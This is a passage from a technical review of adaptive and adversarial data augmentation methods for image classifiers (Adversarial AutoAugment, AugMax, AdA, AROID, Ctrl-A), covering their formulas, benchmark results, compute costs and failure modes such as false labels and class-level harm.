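AutoAugment's controller can also search for difficult alterations if its reward changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, kept its recurrent network and its 16 operations but rewarded it for raising the loss of the classifier in training. This removes the need to train thousands of child networks. Each pass through the data works as follows:

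1. The controller samples eight policies.
2. The program makes eight copies of every batch, alters each copy with a different policy and trains the classifier on all of them.
3. It averages the classifier's loss under each policy over the whole pass, then normalises the eight averages.
4. It adjusts the controller so that policies with a high loss become more likely.

With M policies, the controller's parameters θ change by

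$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde{L}_m\,\nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

where p_m is the probability of policy m, L̃_m is its normalised loss and β is the step size.

In the goldfinch example, the three losses average 0.90. Subtracting this average gives −0.50 for rotation, −0.21 for contrast and +0.71 for solarising. If all three started with a probability of one third, an update with β = 3 would change their probabilities to 17.6%, 23.5% and 58.9%. Solarising would become more common, but the classifier would still train on the other two.

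Zhang and colleagues kept all magnitudes in a moderate range to limit the damage to images. They also dropped AutoAugment's setting for how often to apply each operation, because an operation applied only some of the time takes longer to show its effect on the loss. As they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the policies shifted towards higher magnitudes. The policies also used many shears, translations and rotations, whereas AutoAugment had favoured colour operations.

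The paper reports only clean accuracy. Its ImageNet experiments with ResNet-50 help separate the contributions:

| Policy | Copies of each batch | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 1 | 23.7% |
| Standard augmentation | 8 | 22.7% |
| Random policies | 8 | 21.7% |
| Adversarial policies | 8 | 20.6% |

Adversarial selection accounts for about 1.1 of the 3.1 points between the first and last rows. Random policies add another point, and the remaining point comes from using eight copies and a different learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR, adversarial selection may add nothing, since TrivialAugment matched the method's published accuracy when it also used eight copies.

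Zhang and colleagues also recorded the policies from the ResNet-50 run and replayed them while training other networks. The replay changes over time but doesn't adapt to the new network, so it works as a searched policy. ResNet-200 had an error of 20.0% with AutoAugment, 19.1% with the replay and 18.7% with its own adaptive policy, so most of the improvement over AutoAugment didn't require feedback from ResNet-200. The replay transferred less well to CIFAR-10, where Wide-ResNet-28-10 had an error of 2.7% with AutoAugment, 2.5% with the replay and 1.9% with its own adaptive policy.

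### How adversarial are the policies?

The controller only approximates the maximum in the objective. To find it exactly, Blaas and colleagues applied every policy in a reduced search space to the whole training set after each pass and selected the one with the highest loss. The resulting classifiers did worse on clean images than classifiers trained with Cutout, while classifiers trained with random policies did better.

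The exact search used rotation, inversion and brightness more than half the time and chose the top magnitudes 77% of the time, while Adversarial AutoAugment used its operations almost equally often and chose the top magnitudes less than 30% of the time. Blaas and colleagues conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment works because its controller behaves much like a random policy, with a mild increase in difficulty during training.

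They then tried to produce that increase directly with schedules that combined easy and hard alterations. One schedule, which returned to easy alterations at the end of training, slightly beat random policies on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on CIFAR-100. The other schedules didn't beat random policies on either dataset.

These results weaken the case for adversarial selection on CIFAR, but they don't explain its lead over random policies on ImageNet, where both used eight copies. They also don't show how it affects robustness, because Blaas and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. The alterations with the highest loss might reduce clean accuracy but still improve accuracy on corrupted images.

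### Finding the worst blend with AugMax

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, tested adaptive augmentation on corrupted images. Their method draws AugMix's chains of operations at random, as usual, but doesn't draw the blending weights at random. It looks for the weights that give the classifier the highest loss:

$$m^*, w^* = \arg\max_{m,\,w}\; \ell\big(f(g(x;\,m,w)),\,y\big), \qquad 0 \le m \le 1, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

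Here g is the AugMix blend, m is the weight of the original image and w contains the weights of the chains. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so the program can find them using gradients.

In the earlier AugMix example, the original goldfinch made up 40% of the final image and the solarised chain 12%. If the classifier does badly on solarised images, the search might lower the original's weight m to 0.2 and give the solarised chain three fifths of the remaining 0.8, raising its share to 48%. Nothing in the objective keeps m above zero, so the label stays correct only if the chains are mild enough.

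Wang and colleagues designed AugMax to produce images that are both varied and difficult. They looked at how a network trained with standard augmentation represents different kinds of altered images. AugMix images were widely spread but rarely close to the boundaries between classes, while images with adversarial pixel changes were close to the boundaries but clustered together. AugMax images were both varied and difficult.

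The paper reports improvements over earlier methods of 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C, 0.7 on ImageNet-C and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet-C, a smaller version of ImageNet-C. These gains combine the effects of adversarial blending and a change to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside it. Wang and colleagues write that without the normalisation change, AugMax gave a "relatively marginal improvement over AugMix".

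The new layers, called DuBIN, rescale half of the channels separately for each image and keep different statistics for clean and altered images in the other half. Rescaling each image separately could on its own make a network less sensitive to changes in colour or style, so AugMax with DuBIN should be compared with a fixed pipeline that uses the same layers. AugMax also applies the classification loss to the altered images, while AugMix applies it only to the originals.

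### Changing an image network's weights with AdA

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, proposed an adaptive relative of DeepAugment called AdversarialAugment, or AdA. Where DeepAugment damages an image-to-image network at random, AdA uses the classifier's gradients to find changes to the network's weights that raise the classifier's loss:

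$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\|\phi_i\|} \le \nu$$

The image network c has weights φ, and δ is the change to them. The limit ν applies separately to each layer i. With ν = 0.015, a layer whose weight vector has norm 20 can change by a vector of norm at most 0.3. Calian and colleagues also use a measure of structural similarity to guard against changes that make the altered image too different from the original.

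They tried four image networks. Two of them, EDSR and CAE, also appear in DeepAugment. The other two are U-Net, trained to complete images with missing parts, and VQ-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs images. The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 classifiers. The training images were 128 by 128 pixels, so these scores aren't comparable with those from standard ImageNet training.

| Image network altered by AdA | No other special augmentation | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
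|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| U-Net | 83.5 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| VQ-VAE | 78.3 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| EDSR | 79.6 | 73.6 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| CAE | 86.4 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| All four | 75.0 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 62.9 |

By itself, AdA lowers mCE relative to standard training when it uses EDSR or VQ-VAE, but raises it with U-Net or CAE. With all four networks, mCE is 75.0, which is better than AugMix but not DeepAugment. AdA helps most clearly when combined with both of these hand-designed methods, lowering their mCE from 70.1 to 62.9. This suggests that AdA produces useful alterations that the other two don't.

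AdA and DeepAugment differ in more than adversarial selection, so comparing them doesn't show how much that selection helps. DeepAugment also disturbs the signals inside the image network and isn't restricted to AdA's small weight changes. A direct test would compare random and adversarial changes to the same network within the same limit.

CAE's images lose fine detail. Training on them raised the average error on noise from 76% to 91% but lowered the error on digital corruptions from 62% to 58%. The frequency account doesn't readily explain the higher error on noise, since training without fine detail should make a classifier less sensitive to noise. Clean accuracy also fell sharply, so the classifier may have learned too little from CAE's images to do well on noisy ones.

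On CIFAR-10-C, AdA with EDSR cut the average error from 29.4% to 15.5%. AugMix alone reached 12.3% and DeepAugment alone reached 11.9%, while using both brought the error down to 8.0%. Adding AdA with EDSR to that pair lowered it only to 7.8%, which Calian and colleagues report as a new record. The other four AdA variants they tried with the pair all raised the error. EDSR's small gain came from digital corruptions, where the error fell from 8.9% to 7.6%, while the errors on noise and weather rose slightly.

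### AdA on natural shifts and adversarial attacks

Calian and colleagues also tested the ImageNet classifiers on new photographs and on artistic renditions. The AdA rows below use all four image networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 63.0% | 18.0% |
| AdA | 73.2% | 61.3% | 24.4% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 71.6% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
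| AdA, AugMix and DeepAugment | 69.3% | 57.6% | 27.8% |

AdA raised accuracy on renditions by 6.4 points, and the three methods together raised it by 9.8. Neither helped on ImageNet-V2, where standard training was more accurate than every version of AdA, although the paper claims slightly better generalisation to that test set than earlier methods. AdA with all four networks lost 1.7 points on both the clean images and ImageNet-V2. As with DeepAugment, the benefit seems to depend on whether the shift changes texture and style.

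Some of AdA's gain on natural shifts also reflects higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AdA with EDSR raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test set by 4.0 points. Their formula predicts a gain of about 1.69 × 2.2 = 3.7 points from the increase in clean accuracy alone. The remaining difference is far too small to establish greater robustness with 2,000 test images. When Calian and colleagues added AdA to AugMix and DeepAugment, accuracy on the new test set fell by 2.6 points.

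AdA had a much larger effect on accuracy under adversarial attacks. Under an attack that can change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 17% with standard training to 72% with AdA and EDSR. Two versions of adversarial training on pixel changes, which directly targets such attacks, reached 82% and 86%.

Adversarial training can also improve robustness to corruptions, but unevenly. One version lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 17.4%. The error on noise fell from 43% to 14%, while the error on weather barely changed, from 19.8% to 19.3%. Robustness to small pixel attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how a classifier will perform in fog or snow.

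### A separate policy for each image

AdA and AugMax calculate a new alteration for each image by gradient ascent. A policy network can instead learn to choose suitable operations for each image. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) uses such a network in adversarial training, which can overfit to its training images. The network takes an image as input and assigns probabilities to the options in four groups: flips, crops, changes of colour or shape, and erased areas. The program then samples one option from each group and applies them in that order.

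The reward has two main parts. Vulnerability is the amount by which an adversarial attack raises the classifier's loss on the augmented image. From this the program subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original data. The penalty uses a version of affinity, measured as the rise in loss that augmentation causes in a separate network trained without augmentation:

$$\text{reward} = \text{vulnerability} - \lambda \times \text{rise in loss}$$

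Suppose an attack raises the classifier's loss by 1.0 after a slight rotation and by 1.4 after a severe one. The slight rotation raises the separate network's loss by 0.2, and the severe one raises it by 2.0. With λ = 0.4, the rewards are 1.0 − 0.08 = 0.92 and 1.4 − 0.80 = 0.60. The policy network would learn to choose the slight rotation more often for similar images, even though the severe one leaves the classifier more vulnerable. A diversity term also penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low, so the policy keeps using a range of operations.

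Li and colleagues report that AROID improves resistance to adversarial attacks more than competing augmentation methods do. They designed its reward for this purpose, and the result doesn't show that the classifier will be more accurate in fog or at a new hospital. The penalty could even make the policy less likely to choose augmentations that would help with a large shift, because it lowers the reward for images that are unfamiliar to the separate network.

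### Adjusting strength from training feedback

Some adaptive policies regulate the training loss instead of maximising it. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) treats augmentation as a control problem. After every five passes through the training data, it compares the training loss on altered images with the loss on unaltered validation images. It strengthens the alterations if the training loss is too low relative to the validation loss and weakens them if it is too high.

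The program controls strength through a number ξ, the fraction of its normal accuracy that the classifier should keep when an operation is at its upper limit. With κ as the ratio of training loss to validation loss, the update is

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi + k(1-\xi)(\kappa - \kappa_{\text{target}})$$

where k controls the speed of adjustment.

Suppose ξ is 0.90, κ is 1.2, the target is 2 and k is 1. The new value of ξ is 0.90 + 0.10 × (1.2 − 2) = 0.82. If the classifier gets 90% of clean validation images right, the program now allows each operation to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 0.82 × 90 = 74%. It tests rotated validation images and finds accuracy falls to this level at 30°. For the next five passes, it draws rotations of up to 30° in either direction. It sets separate limits for the other operations.

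Christensen and colleagues compared Ctrl-A with TrivialAugment on clean images, using the same operations and strength ranges for both:

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment | Ctrl-A |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| SVHN without extra images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 70.6% |
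| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 72.1% |

Ctrl-A applied two operations to each image and TrivialAugment only one, so feedback may not account for the whole difference. In a longer CIFAR-10 experiment without Cutout, TrivialAugment reached 97.9%, Ctrl-A with one operation 98.0%, and Ctrl-A with two operations 98.2%. Comparing TrivialAugment with one-operation Ctrl-A is the fairer test of feedback, and the gap between them is smaller than the reported uncertainty for TrivialAugment.

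The feedback had a clearer effect when the rest of the training recipe changed. As Christensen and colleagues reduced the size of the Cutout square, models trained with TrivialAugment became less accurate and eventually began to overfit. Ctrl-A compensated by strengthening its other operations, and accuracy stayed about the same. An adaptive policy may therefore reduce the need to retune augmentation for a new setup, even if it barely improves the best accuracy.

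Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025), in *Sample-aware RandAugment*, adjust strength for each image according to the classifier's confidence. The program first trains the classifier on half of a batch with random magnitudes. It then runs the unaltered images in the other half through the classifier and gives each a magnitude of

$$\text{magnitude} = \left(\frac{p \cdot l}{\|p\|\,\|l\|}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where p contains the predicted probabilities and l has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The exponent γ adjusts the scale for the number of classes.

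With γ = 1 and two classes, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 has a magnitude of 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99. If the probability is only 0.4, the magnitude is 0.4/√(0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.55. With a maximum rotation of 30°, the first image could rotate by 30° and the second by 17°. The policy therefore makes easy images harder by changing them more than images that are already difficult.

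With this adaptive method, ResNet-50 reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.1% for both TrivialAugment and RandAugment. Xiao and colleagues had retrained RandAugment for 270 epochs because its original result of 77.6% came from only 180. The new training setup therefore improved RandAugment by 0.5 percentage points, more than the adaptive method's 0.2-point advantage over the retrained version.

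An experiment on CIFAR-100 measures the value of confidence scores more directly. Setting γ to zero makes every magnitude in the second half of the batch equal to 1, whatever the classifier predicts. Accuracy was then 84.4%, compared with 84.6% with the best other setting.

The Ctrl-A and Sample-aware RandAugment papers report no results on corrupted images or new domains. The nearest test is ImageNet-LT, in which some classes have very few training images. Sample-aware RandAugment reached 46.8% accuracy on it, compared with 45.2% for RandAugment. That gain is useful when classes are unbalanced, but ImageNet-LT doesn't test whether a classifier recognises familiar classes under new conditions.

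### Rewards measured on shifted data

None of the six adaptive methods above uses accuracy on a new hospital, camera or place as its reward. Their signals contain different information, and people still choose which kinds of change the classifier may encounter.

| Method | Signal that adjusts the policy | Choices that people supply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial AutoAugment | Loss on altered training images | Operations and magnitude range | Clean accuracy |
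| AugMax | Loss on blended training images | AugMix's operations | Corrupted images |
| AdA | Loss on images from altered networks | Image networks and limits on change | Corrupted images |
| AROID | Vulnerability to attack, with a penalty for unfamiliar images | Attack type, operations and penalty weight | Adversarial attacks |
| Ctrl-A | Training loss compared with validation loss | Operations and target ratio | Clean accuracy |
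| Sample-aware RandAugment | Confidence on unaltered training images | Operations and confidence scale | Clean accuracy |

Calian and colleagues state that a theoretical guarantee for AdA would require the possible alterations to include every corruption that can occur at test time and never change the correct label. The designer must know a set broad enough to contain all these corruptions, but doesn't have to know how common each will be.

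To check this assumption, Calian and colleagues adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE to reproduce the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Both networks could approximate most of them, though not brightness or snow. This result supports the choice of networks but doesn't show that AdA generated those corruptions during training. The test penalised large weight changes but did not impose AdA's strict limit ν, and AdA selects changes that raise the loss, whether or not they resemble a test corruption.

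A policy's reward can be the classifier's performance on deliberately altered validation images. Christensen and colleagues describe a method for recognising cervical cells that uses this reward to adjust the probability of each operation. The reward can measure robustness, but only to the alterations chosen for validation. If the final test uses similar alterations, training and test overlap.

For domain generalisation, the aim is to train on several sources, such as hospitals, and do well on one that was absent from training. A policy search could use accuracy on a held-out source as its reward:

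$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\;\text{accuracy}\big(w(\tau),\, D_{\text{held-out}}\big)$$

Here w(τ) is the classifier's weights after training on the other sources with policy τ. If hospitals A and B supply the training images, hospital C could supply the reward and hospital D the final test. The search needs labelled images from C and a record of which hospital each image came from, but no images from D. C must also differ from A and B in a way that resembles the shift at D. If C uses another stain and D has a blurrier scanner, a reward from C may favour colour changes that don't help at D.

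Other methods for handling new domains do not use a held-out reward. Wang and colleagues cite work by Volpi, Zhao and their colleagues that adds training images from a fictitious adversarial domain. This requires no images from the real target, but the fictitious domain may not resemble the target. Wang and colleagues also cite Robey and colleagues, who generate difficult versions of natural changes such as snow and shadow and later extended the idea to domain generalisation. This approach needs more specific information, because someone has to decide which natural changes to model.

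A fair comparison would give a fixed pipeline the same information as the adaptive policy. If an adaptive policy uses 500 labelled images from hospital C, researchers could use those images to tune RandAugment's magnitude or add them to the training data. They should also allow each method a similar number of trials. At an accuracy of 80%, a score from 500 images has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If 100 equally good policies had independent errors, the one with the highest score would appear about 4.5 points better than it really was. Testing the policies on the same images correlates their errors and reduces this effect, but the selected policy still needs a test on images from hospital D that were not used in the search.

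## What does adaptive augmentation cost, and what can go wrong?

Adaptive augmentation can make training take several times more computation when it searches for a new alteration of every image. It can also train the classifier on incorrect labels, or raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Fixed pipelines share several of these problems. Some of the others have not yet been measured and are only inferred from how the methods work.

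| Problem | Evidence for adaptive policies | Does it affect fixed pipelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Counts of the work per training step | Yes, usually less |
| False labels | Argument; clean accuracy does fall, but it may have other causes | Yes |
| Harm to particular classes | Argument | Yes, with measurements |
| Unstable feedback | Measurements on one method | No |
| Sensitivity to the limit on strength | Measurements | Yes |
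| A policy that others can't reproduce | Argument; repeated runs give similar accuracy | Rarely |
| Tuning to one benchmark | Some signs in published experiments | Yes |
| Worse recognition of unfamiliar objects | Measurements on adversarial training only | Yes, for Mixup and CutMix |

### Counting the computation

Ordinary training runs the classifier forwards on an image to get its loss, then backwards to find out how to change the weights. AdA, which alters images by changing the weights of an image network, finds a difficult alteration by gradient ascent. Every step of that search needs its own forward and backward pass through the classifier. After K steps, the classifier still needs one more pair of passes to learn from the result, so

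$$\text{training cost} \approx (K+1) \times \text{ordinary cost}$$

With K = 5 steps, a one-day run takes about six days. Calian and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, which multiplies the running time by 11 and 4 respectively. These are minimum figures, because each step also runs the image network forwards and backwards.

AdA needs extra memory too, because every training image gets its own set of changed weights. The largest of the four image networks, CAE, takes about 9 megabytes, so a batch of 4,096 images would need some 37 gigabytes for the weight changes alone. On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues avoided this by searching for one image's alteration at a time on each chip, which saves memory but gives up parallel computation. To save computing resources, they also trained on smaller images, with about a third of the usual number of pixels.

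A policy network spreads the computation needed for learning over many images. Li and colleagues calculate that AROID adds at most about 43.6% to the computation for adversarial training, or about 10% if they train the policy network less often and on fewer samples. But adversarial training with their ten-step attack already takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Ctrl-A needs no gradient search. Every five epochs, it tests each operation at ten strengths on 1,000 validation images. On CIFAR-10, this adds 10,000 forward passes per operation to the forward and backward passes for 245,000 training images. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, each operation adds about 1.4% to training compute, and a dozen add about 16%. Christensen and colleagues describe Ctrl-A's compute requirements as close to TrivialAugment's. That description fits larger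 datasets better, because the validation set doesn't have to grow with the training set.

| Method | Main source of extra work | Estimated cost, ordinary training = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-A, CIFAR-10 | Tests of each operation | 1.2 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | Three predictions per image | 3 |
| AdA, ImageNet | 3 search steps | at least 4 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | 8 copies of each batch | 8 |
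| AdA, CIFAR-10 | 10 search steps | at least 11 |
| AROID, cheaper setting | Attack and policy learning | 12 |
| AROID, costliest setting | Attack and policy learning | 16 |

These estimates come from counting passes, so actual running times will differ. They are all small compared with the compute AutoAugment's search needs, but a searched policy can be reused in many later training runs, while an adaptive method adds overhead to every run.

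### Would a fixed pipeline do as well with the same budget?

On CIFAR-10-C, a fixed pipeline of AugMix and DeepAugment scored within 0.2 points of the same pipeline with AdA added, while using a small fraction of the compute.

On ImageNet-C, AdA lowered that pair's mCE by 7.2 points. Both versions trained for 90 passes through the data, so the one with AdA used at least four times as much computation. A fair test would give the fixed pipeline the same amount of computation, perhaps through longer training or a larger network. In results cited by Calian and colleagues, the mCE of AugMix with DeepAugment fell from 53.6 with ResNet-50 to 44.5 with ResNeXt-101 32x8d, which needs roughly four times the arithmetic per image. That 9.1-point reduction is larger than AdA's, although the experiments used different image sizes and the larger network also needs more computation to run after training.

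Evidence from clean images is mixed. With eight copies of each batch, random policies matched Adversarial AutoAugment on CIFAR but stayed 1.1 points behind it on ImageNet. Christensen and colleagues found that TrivialAugment kept improving on CIFAR-10 as they lengthened training from 200 to 500 passes, so results at the usual training length understate what a fixed policy can do. It is still unknown whether the gap would close on ImageNet-C.

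Adaptive augmentation can also take less compute than tuning a fixed pipeline. Li and colleagues compared AROID with IDBH, a fixed pipeline for adversarial training that is tuned by doing a complete adversarial training run for each candidate. Finding a policy for a small network on CIFAR-10 took 412 hours with IDBH and 9 hours with AROID on the same type of chip. TrivialAugment needs no search, but with a larger network its accuracy under attack was 53.9%, compared with 55.3% for IDBH and 55.9% for AROID.

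### When a difficult image has a false label

A random policy will occasionally recolour a bird so that it looks like another species. If the classifier correctly recognises the new species, training penalises it because the image still has the old label. An adversarial policy favours such images because it is trained to increase the classifier's loss.

Training only on the altered images that a classifier gets wrong can raise the share of false labels, and this can become more harmful as the classifier improves. Suppose a program makes 1,000 altered images, and 20 of them no longer show the original class, so 2% of the labels are false. The classifier's prediction differs from the label on 18 of those 20 images and on 98 of the other 980. If training used only these 116 images, 16% of the labels would be false. Later in training, the classifier might get only 20 of the 980 wrong. If its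 predictions still differed from the same 18 false labels, those would make up 47% of the 38 selected images. Real methods select less sharply than in this illustration.

The expected symptom is a fall in clean accuracy. The table shows the clean accuracy that Calian and colleagues report for AdA without AugMix or DeepAugment.

| Image network altered by AdA | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 74.9% | 91.2% |
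| U-Net | 70.6% | 92.6% |
| VQ-VAE | 60.3% | 78.3% |
| EDSR | 73.1% | 93.4% |
| CAE | 56.7% | 75.2% |
| All four | 73.2% | 88.5% |

The severe losses with VQ-VAE and CAE may come from blur rather than false labels. Both networks blur images, and AdA trains the classifier only on altered images. The early experiments with defocus blur showed that training only on blurred images can destroy accuracy on sharp ones, even when every label is correct. The last row also suggests that blur is the cause. When AdA used all four networks, VQ-VAE and CAE still produced half of the ImageNet training images, but clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Asking people to label a sample of the altered images would help distinguish the two explanations.

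The lost accuracy matters to anyone whose images are mostly clean. By the paper's figures, AdA with VQ-VAE lowers the average error on ImageNet-C by about 3 points but raises the clean error by about 15, so it would reduce total errors only if more than about four in five images were as damaged as those in the benchmark. With all four networks, the corruption error falls by about 5.5 points, and only about one in four images would need to be that damaged.

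Fixed pipelines lose clean accuracy too. In the same ImageNet experiments, AugMix with DeepAugment scored 71.6%, which is 3.3 points below standard training.

### What the safeguards can detect

The simplest safeguard is to limit how much augmentation can change an image. AdA checks an altered image's structural similarity to the original and blends the two if they differ too much. To choose the blend, it tests nine, fits a curve to their distances from the original, and estimates the strongest blend within the allowed distance. The curve may fit poorly, so the check is only approximate.

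Structural similarity is also a poor measure of whether an augmented image keeps its label. A recoloured bird keeps its outline and most of its texture, so it can pass a similarity check even if its new colours are those of another species. A heavily blurred image may fail the check even though people can still recognise the object.

AROID's penalty for unfamiliar images may catch a recoloured bird that no longer fits its label, but it can't distinguish that bird from a correctly labelled one in an unfamiliar style.

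Ctrl-A relies on average accuracy across classes, so it could accept an operation that makes every 6 look like a 9 and every 9 look like a 6 but leaves the other eight digits readable. If the classifier was 90% accurate on every digit, this operation would lower its average accuracy to 72%, or 80% of its previous level. Ctrl-A can allow an operation to reduce accuracy to as little as half its previous level.

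Calian and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of label-preserving alterations can be unreasonable. They also analyse an idealised AdA under a weaker assumption, with two classes and unlimited training data:

$$\text{error} \le \gamma + (1 - a)$$

Here γ is the share of images close enough to the class boundary that an alteration could change their label, and a is the share of test corruptions that the allowed alterations cover. If γ is 3% and a is 95%, the error is at most 8%. Allowing stronger alterations increases both γ and a, which reduces the error from uncovered corruptions but increases the risk of error from changed labels.

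### Harm hidden by average accuracy

Augmentation can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports that random cropping reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Because the average covers 1,000 classes, this 22-point loss lowers it by only 0.022 points, which small gains in other classes easily hide. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, also hurt some classes, so augmentation isn't the only cause.

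In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) report that the augmentation with the best average accuracy can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20 points. They checked the affected classes against more careful annotations that allow several labels per image. Most of these classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in photographs, or differed only in fine detail. In many apparent losses, therefore, the classifier had given a different but defensible answer, but other losses were real. They improved accuracy on the affected classes by choosing the augmentation for those classes separately.

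Both studies concern augmentation in general, and neither tests whether adaptation makes the harm better or worse. It could worsen the harm, because classes that differ only in fine detail tend to have a high loss, and a policy that selects for high loss may erase that detail. It could also reduce the harm, because a policy that adjusts to each image could learn to leave a bird's colours alone while recolouring cars. Sample-aware RandAugment already uses milder alterations when the classifier's confidence is low, which might protect ambiguous classes. Testing these ideas would require only the accuracy for each class, which any of these experiments could report.

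### Unstable feedback and limits on strength

A policy that adjusts to the classifier can overcorrect. To test this, Christensen and colleagues changed Ctrl-A's target for the ratio of training loss to validation loss partway through training. They ran the test with the gain k, which sets the speed of adjustment, at 0.25, 1 and 4. The ratio adapted slowly at the lowest gain and oscillated at the highest.

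The update rule explains the oscillation. Suppose the control number ξ is 0.80 and chance pushes the measured loss ratio 0.3 above its target. The rule changes ξ by k × 0.20 × 0.3, which is 0.015 at the lowest gain (k = 0.25), 0.06 at the middle one (k = 1) and 0.24 at the highest (k = 4). At the highest gain, a chance fluctuation would make the program weaken its alterations drastically and then strengthen them again later. Christensen and colleagues chose a gain of 1 and normally cap each change at 0.1. Their test concerned the loss ratio, so it doesn't show how much oscillation harms the final classifier.

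Feedback can also fail when augmentation strength reaches its limit. With a high target of 2.5, the program reached that limit after a few rounds of adjustment and could no longer control the ratio.

People set the limits on augmentation strength, and their choice can matter as much as the feedback. On CIFAR-10 without Cutout, Ctrl-A with two operations reached 97.8% accuracy with RandAugment's range of strengths and 98.2% with a range that Christensen and colleagues designed. The same change raised TrivialAugment from 97.5% to 97.9%, so it helped both methods about equally.

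AdA's limit is harder to set because the same value can change images by different amounts, depending on the image network. At a limit of 0.0075, EDSR produced images almost identical to the originals, and doubling the limit gave enough variety. VQ-VAE and CAE severely distorted small CIFAR images even at very low limits. AROID's penalty weight serves the same purpose as AdA's limit, and Li and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.4, depending on the network, the dataset and the stage of training.

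### Reproducing a changing policy

Anyone can apply AutoAugment's 25 sub-policies from a published table. An adaptive policy depends on the classifier, the order of the training images and the random seed, so a second run produces a different sequence of alterations. This makes it hard to tell whether a change in accuracy came from the policy or from another part of the training code.

Different policies can lead to similar results. Across five runs on each dataset, Ctrl-A's accuracy was about as uncertain as TrivialAugment's, at ±0.08 versus ±0.07 points on CIFAR-10 and ±0.23 versus ±0.22 points on CIFAR-100.

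Saving the policy makes an exact record possible. Ctrl-A needs only two numbers per operation every five passes. AROID needs a copy of its policy network from each pass, or 200 copies for a standard CIFAR run. Li and colleagues replayed such copies while training new classifiers:

| Policy learned on | New classifier | Accuracy under attack, replayed policy | Accuracy under attack, new adaptive policy |
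|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 51.3% |

The replay takes about as much compute as a fixed policy and keeps most of the benefit. This suggests that feedback from the particular classifier contributes little to AROID's gains, at least on these small images.

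### Tuning to one benchmark

An adaptive method has many settings that people choose by looking at results, and those choices can favour the benchmark they used. Christensen and colleagues picked Ctrl-A's target ratio and number of operations from a plot of accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, then reported results on the same test set. They kept the settings unchanged for other datasets, which is a better test. Ctrl-A's clearest lead over TrivialAugment on CIFAR-10 also came from a modified training setup, which they introduced after the standard one showed no advantage. They changed the setup because Cutout masks the differences between methods, which is a sensible reason, but the result needs repeating in setups that other groups choose.

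Li and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best under attack on the test images, a common practice in adversarial training. This inflates scores for both fixed and adaptive policies. An adaptive policy can also become good at producing only the kind of difficulty it is rewarded for, such as vulnerability to small pixel attacks in AROID. Fixed pipelines carry a similar risk, as Patch Gaussian's poor transfer beyond ImageNet-C showed.

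### Recognising unfamiliar objects

A deployed classifier may receive an image of an object that belongs to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging such an image instead of assigning it a known label. Robustness might interfere with this, since a classifier that learns to ignore many differences could also ignore the ones that mark an object as unfamiliar.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 models, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. It applied 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images to each model, using eight sets of such images. Its main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

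| Training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, zero budget | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.9% | 88.6% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training, budget of 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
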